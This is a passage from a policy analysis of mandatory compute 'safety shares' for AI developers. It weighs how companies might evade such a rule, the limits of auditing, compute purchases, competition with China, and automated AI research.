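The easiest way around a safety share is to relabel capabilities research as safety work. With b = 1, if a third of the 15 points that a developer moves into safety is really capabilities research, the pace falls to 0.89 instead of 0.84. Anthropic argues that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can count chips, but it is harder to tell whether an experiment is for safety or capabilities.

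Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on research inputs needs audited reports of how companies use their compute, since a company could otherwise do prohibited work on unmonitored machines. In the longer version of their proposal, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of randomly chosen projects, and estimate that thorough auditing could hold errors to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to enforce a cap that removes most capabilities research, but it is less reassuring for a safety share, because Anthropic's reported safety share is only 6% of research compute.

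Honest safety research can also improve capabilities. For instance, a better way of finding a model's mistakes may help a company train a more useful model. If a fifth of the extra safety work has this effect, capabilities research effectively loses 12 points instead of 15. Dean and Larsen would count any work that significantly benefits capabilities as capabilities research. This closes the loophole but could discourage commercially useful safety research. Gan finds that such spillovers increase the losses from committing to a fixed share before anyone knows how safety research works.

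Developers could respond by buying more compute. A company that moves from a 5% to a 20% safety share needs 19% more total research compute to restore the amount it uses for capabilities. It could probably buy that much, since Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rule would then raise the cost of progress without slowing it much, and safety research would get more compute than if total research compute stayed fixed. But if every large developer tried this at once, they would bid up the price of chips.

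When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the chips allocated to them in the workloads it analysed fell by a further 59% in a week. Its researchers moved compute to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. A safety share would avoid this shift between models by covering all of a company's research, but it could not stop compute from moving to companies outside the rule.

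The main developers not covered by an American rule would be Chinese. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts American AI compute at about nine times China's. If every American developer cut its capabilities resources by 16%, the ratio would fall to about 7.6, so the United States would keep most of its advantage. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. Neither argument applies to American competitors small enough to be exempt.

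Automated research is the hardest complication to quantify. According to the Korean summary, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research tasks in August. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all need doing, some of which only people can do. While those human tasks limit the pace of research, a developer could move some of its AI agents to safety work without slowing capabilities research much. As AI systems take over the remaining human tasks, each agent would contribute more to capabilities research, so the same safety share would slow it more.

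Automation may also change how much a compulsory safety share achieves. Anthropic had Claude train models on its own to reduce common alignment failures, as measured by public benchmarks. If such work can reduce failures in real use, a given amount of safety compute will accomplish much more than it does now. But the value of the share depends on the research it funds, and Anthropic describes measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging".
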